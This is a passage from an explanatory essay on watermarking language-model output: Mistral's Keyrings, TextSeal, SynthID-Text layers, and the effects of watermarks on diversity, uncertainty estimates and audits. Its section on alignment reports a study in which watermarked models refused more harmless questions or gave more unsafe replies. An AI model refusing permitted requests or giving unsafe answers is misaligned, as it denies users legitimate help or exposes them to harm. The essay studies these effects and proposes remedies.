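TextSeal restores some of the variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token. The second key has a probability α of being chosen, up to one half. The detector doesn't know which key produced a token, so it scores the token under both and takes a weighted average. The wrong key adds noise but no signal, which increases the text that simple scoring needs by a factor of

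1 / (α² + (1 − α)²)

This is 1.2 times as much text at α = 0.1 and twice as much at α = 0.5.

Two keys can restore only part of the variety. With four equally likely tokens, the keys produce different tokens 75% of the time, so an even choice between the keys restores an average of 0.75 of the original 2 bits. When one token has a probability of 95%, the keys produce different tokens less than 10% of the time, but a single different token can change the rest of a reply.

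Mistral published another solution, Keyrings, on 2 December 2026. The provider has a set of keyrings, each holding several secret keys, and picks one keyring at random for each request without revealing which, so repeated prompts can receive different replies. Mistral's tests used between 1 and 64 keyrings.

In the simplest case, where the prompt and keyring together determine the whole reply, ten requests with 64 keyrings would produce about nine different texts if the model rarely repeated itself. That would usually be enough for an uncertainty estimate. But 64 keyrings can't represent every probability precisely. An answer with a true probability of 60% would appear under 60% of the keyrings on average, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and drawing more samples with the same keyrings would not reduce that error. A harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have a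 6% chance of appearing under at least one of the 64.

More keyrings also make detection harder. A detector that tries all 64 must use a threshold 64 times as strict for each, or it will falsely flag too many writers. Meeting the stricter threshold requires about ln 64, or 4.2 nats, of additional evidence.

Even so, Mistral measured the 91% to 95% detection rate on replies of only 256 tokens. When each watermark was allowed the same increase in shared wording between repeated replies, Keyrings detected more replies than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, both on Mistral's own model and on two Qwen models. Part of the improvement comes from the detector, TextOrca, which also found more watermarked replies in the same TextSeal texts than TextSeal's own detector did. An optional setting mixes private randomness into the choice of tokens, which makes replies more varied but slightly harder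 to detect. Mistral found no significant difference in quality.

Shared wording is a reasonable measure of diversity for users who want a different poem each time. But it doesn't measure whether different answers stay in the right proportions, which an uncertainty estimate requires.

Speculative decoding uses the same randomness, so a stronger watermark can make the large model accept fewer drafted tokens. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off.

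### How layers use up entropy

Each layer of SynthID-Text's tournament leaves less entropy, on average, for the next. *More Haste, Less Speed* proves this by noting that the altered distributions, averaged over keys, equal the original one, and that the entropy of an average is never less than the average of the entropies. With two equally likely tokens, for example, the first layer lowers the average entropy from 1 bit to 0.91.

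The paper weakens each layer by mixing 80% of the altered distribution with 20% of the one before it. In the same example, when the two tokens' random bits differ, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The first layer's signal falls by 20%, but its use of entropy falls by 37%, which leaves more entropy for the other layers. With 30 layers on a small Llama model and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weakening the layers raised the detection rate from 75.1% to 79.7% for 150-token texts and from 93.8% to 94.5% for 250-token texts. The gain was larger for the shorter texts, which contain less evidence of the watermark.

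### Watermarks that change a model's behaviour

A watermark can also affect how safe and helpful a model is. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi added green-list and Gumbel watermarks to aligned models. Both lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA in all four main models, but their other effects varied. Phi-3-mini's refusals of harmless questions increased by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with the Gumbel scheme. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless questions but gave more unsafe replies, by 1.2% and 3.9%.

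A green list can cause such shifts directly, since it may favour "Sure" over "Sorry" by chance. The Gumbel result is more surprising, because that scheme is distortion-free on average over keys. One possible explanation is that the same markers come just before every reply in a chat. If the seed depends on those markers, a single key gives the first word the same random numbers for every prompt. A key that happens to favour "Sorry" would then cause extra refusals across the whole test. Changing keys between requests should average out that effect.

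Verma and colleagues' remedy is to generate two to four watermarked replies and let a reward model choose the best. With four candidates, the watermarked models were at least as truthful as the unwatermarked ones. With two, the detector missed 6.4% of Llama's replies watermarked with the green list, compared with 6.5% before, and 3.3% of those watermarked with the Gumbel scheme, up from 2.5%. The ordinary Gumbel scheme would make all the candidates identical, so the researchers added randomness to the choice of token, and their version is no longer exactly distortion-free.

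Choosing the best of several replies can improve a model even without a watermark, so the recovery doesn't prove that the watermark has become harmless. Choosing this way also narrows the output again. If the reward model always prefers an answer the model gives 60% of the time, choosing from four candidates raises its share to 97%. Ten such replies would all agree on it 77% of the time, compared with 0.6% before. If that answer is wrong, the uncertainty estimate will usually miss the mistake.

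How often users see a harmful reply depends on how the reward model ranks it. If 1% of candidates were harmful and the reward model always ranked them last, users would see one only when all four candidates were harmful, or once in 100 million requests. If it always ranked them first, users would see one in almost 4% of requests. An auditor therefore has to test the complete system, including the selection step.

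### A factual answer, a program and an essay

The table covers three chatbot outputs, which are a one-sentence answer about sotorasib, a short program and an essay. If the model gives G12C a probability of 60% and G12D 40%, that choice has 0.67 nats of entropy, and the rest of the sentence might add 0.5. For the program and the essay, the table uses the aligned Gemma model's entropy per token on code and stories, respectively. The last two rows assume that repeated samples can differ.

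| | Factual answer, 12 tokens | Program, 200 tokens | Essay, 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, in nats | 1.2 | 8 | 460 |
| Most watermark evidence at a 12% budget | 0.14 | 0.9 | 55 |
| Watermark | Fails | Unreliable | Works |
| Uncertainty from ten samples | Works if training has preserved the doubt | Works if software compares what the programs do | Fails on whole essays |
| Audit by sampling | Works with many different questions | Works with many different tasks | Works with many different subjects |

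Detecting 80% of watermarked answers at a 1% false-positive rate requires 3.2 nats of evidence. The factual answer contains less than that, even if the watermark key uses all its entropy, and more than half of that entropy is the model's doubt about the mutation. A strong watermark would hide this doubt and still be too weak to detect reliably, so the provider loses almost nothing by leaving such answers unmarked. If training has already raised the 60% probability to 98.3%, ten samples will disagree only 16% of the time, and a higher temperature will mostly change the wording. The token probabilities or a probe of the network's activations would be more useful.

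As calculated earlier, the key would have to take at least 41% of the program's entropy, leaving less variety between drafts. A longer program is easier to mark. At the same entropy per token, 1,000 tokens would provide about 4.7 nats at a 12% budget, although only an excellent detector could use them fully. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, designed distortion-free watermarks for low-entropy text such as code. To estimate uncertainty, software can run ten programs on the same inputs and group them by their outputs, so that differences in variable names don't count. Raising entropy during training may also help if the user can test a hundred attempts and keep one that works.

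The essay has far more entropy than the watermark needs. Even a 2% budget would provide about 9 nats, so the provider can leave nearly all the variety for users who repeat a prompt. Comparing ten complete essays reveals little about their accuracy, because they will differ whether or not their facts are right. It is better to ask the model several times about one factual claim from the essay, as a separate question.

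Verbalized sampling or annotation training could make the essays more varied, which would help a user looking for an unusual idea. *PRISM* (2026) notes that repeated samples from a narrowed model keep following the same paths, which makes rare but better outputs harder to find. An auditor should vary the prompts but test the chatbot as released, because a more varied version might produce harmful essays that the released one never would.
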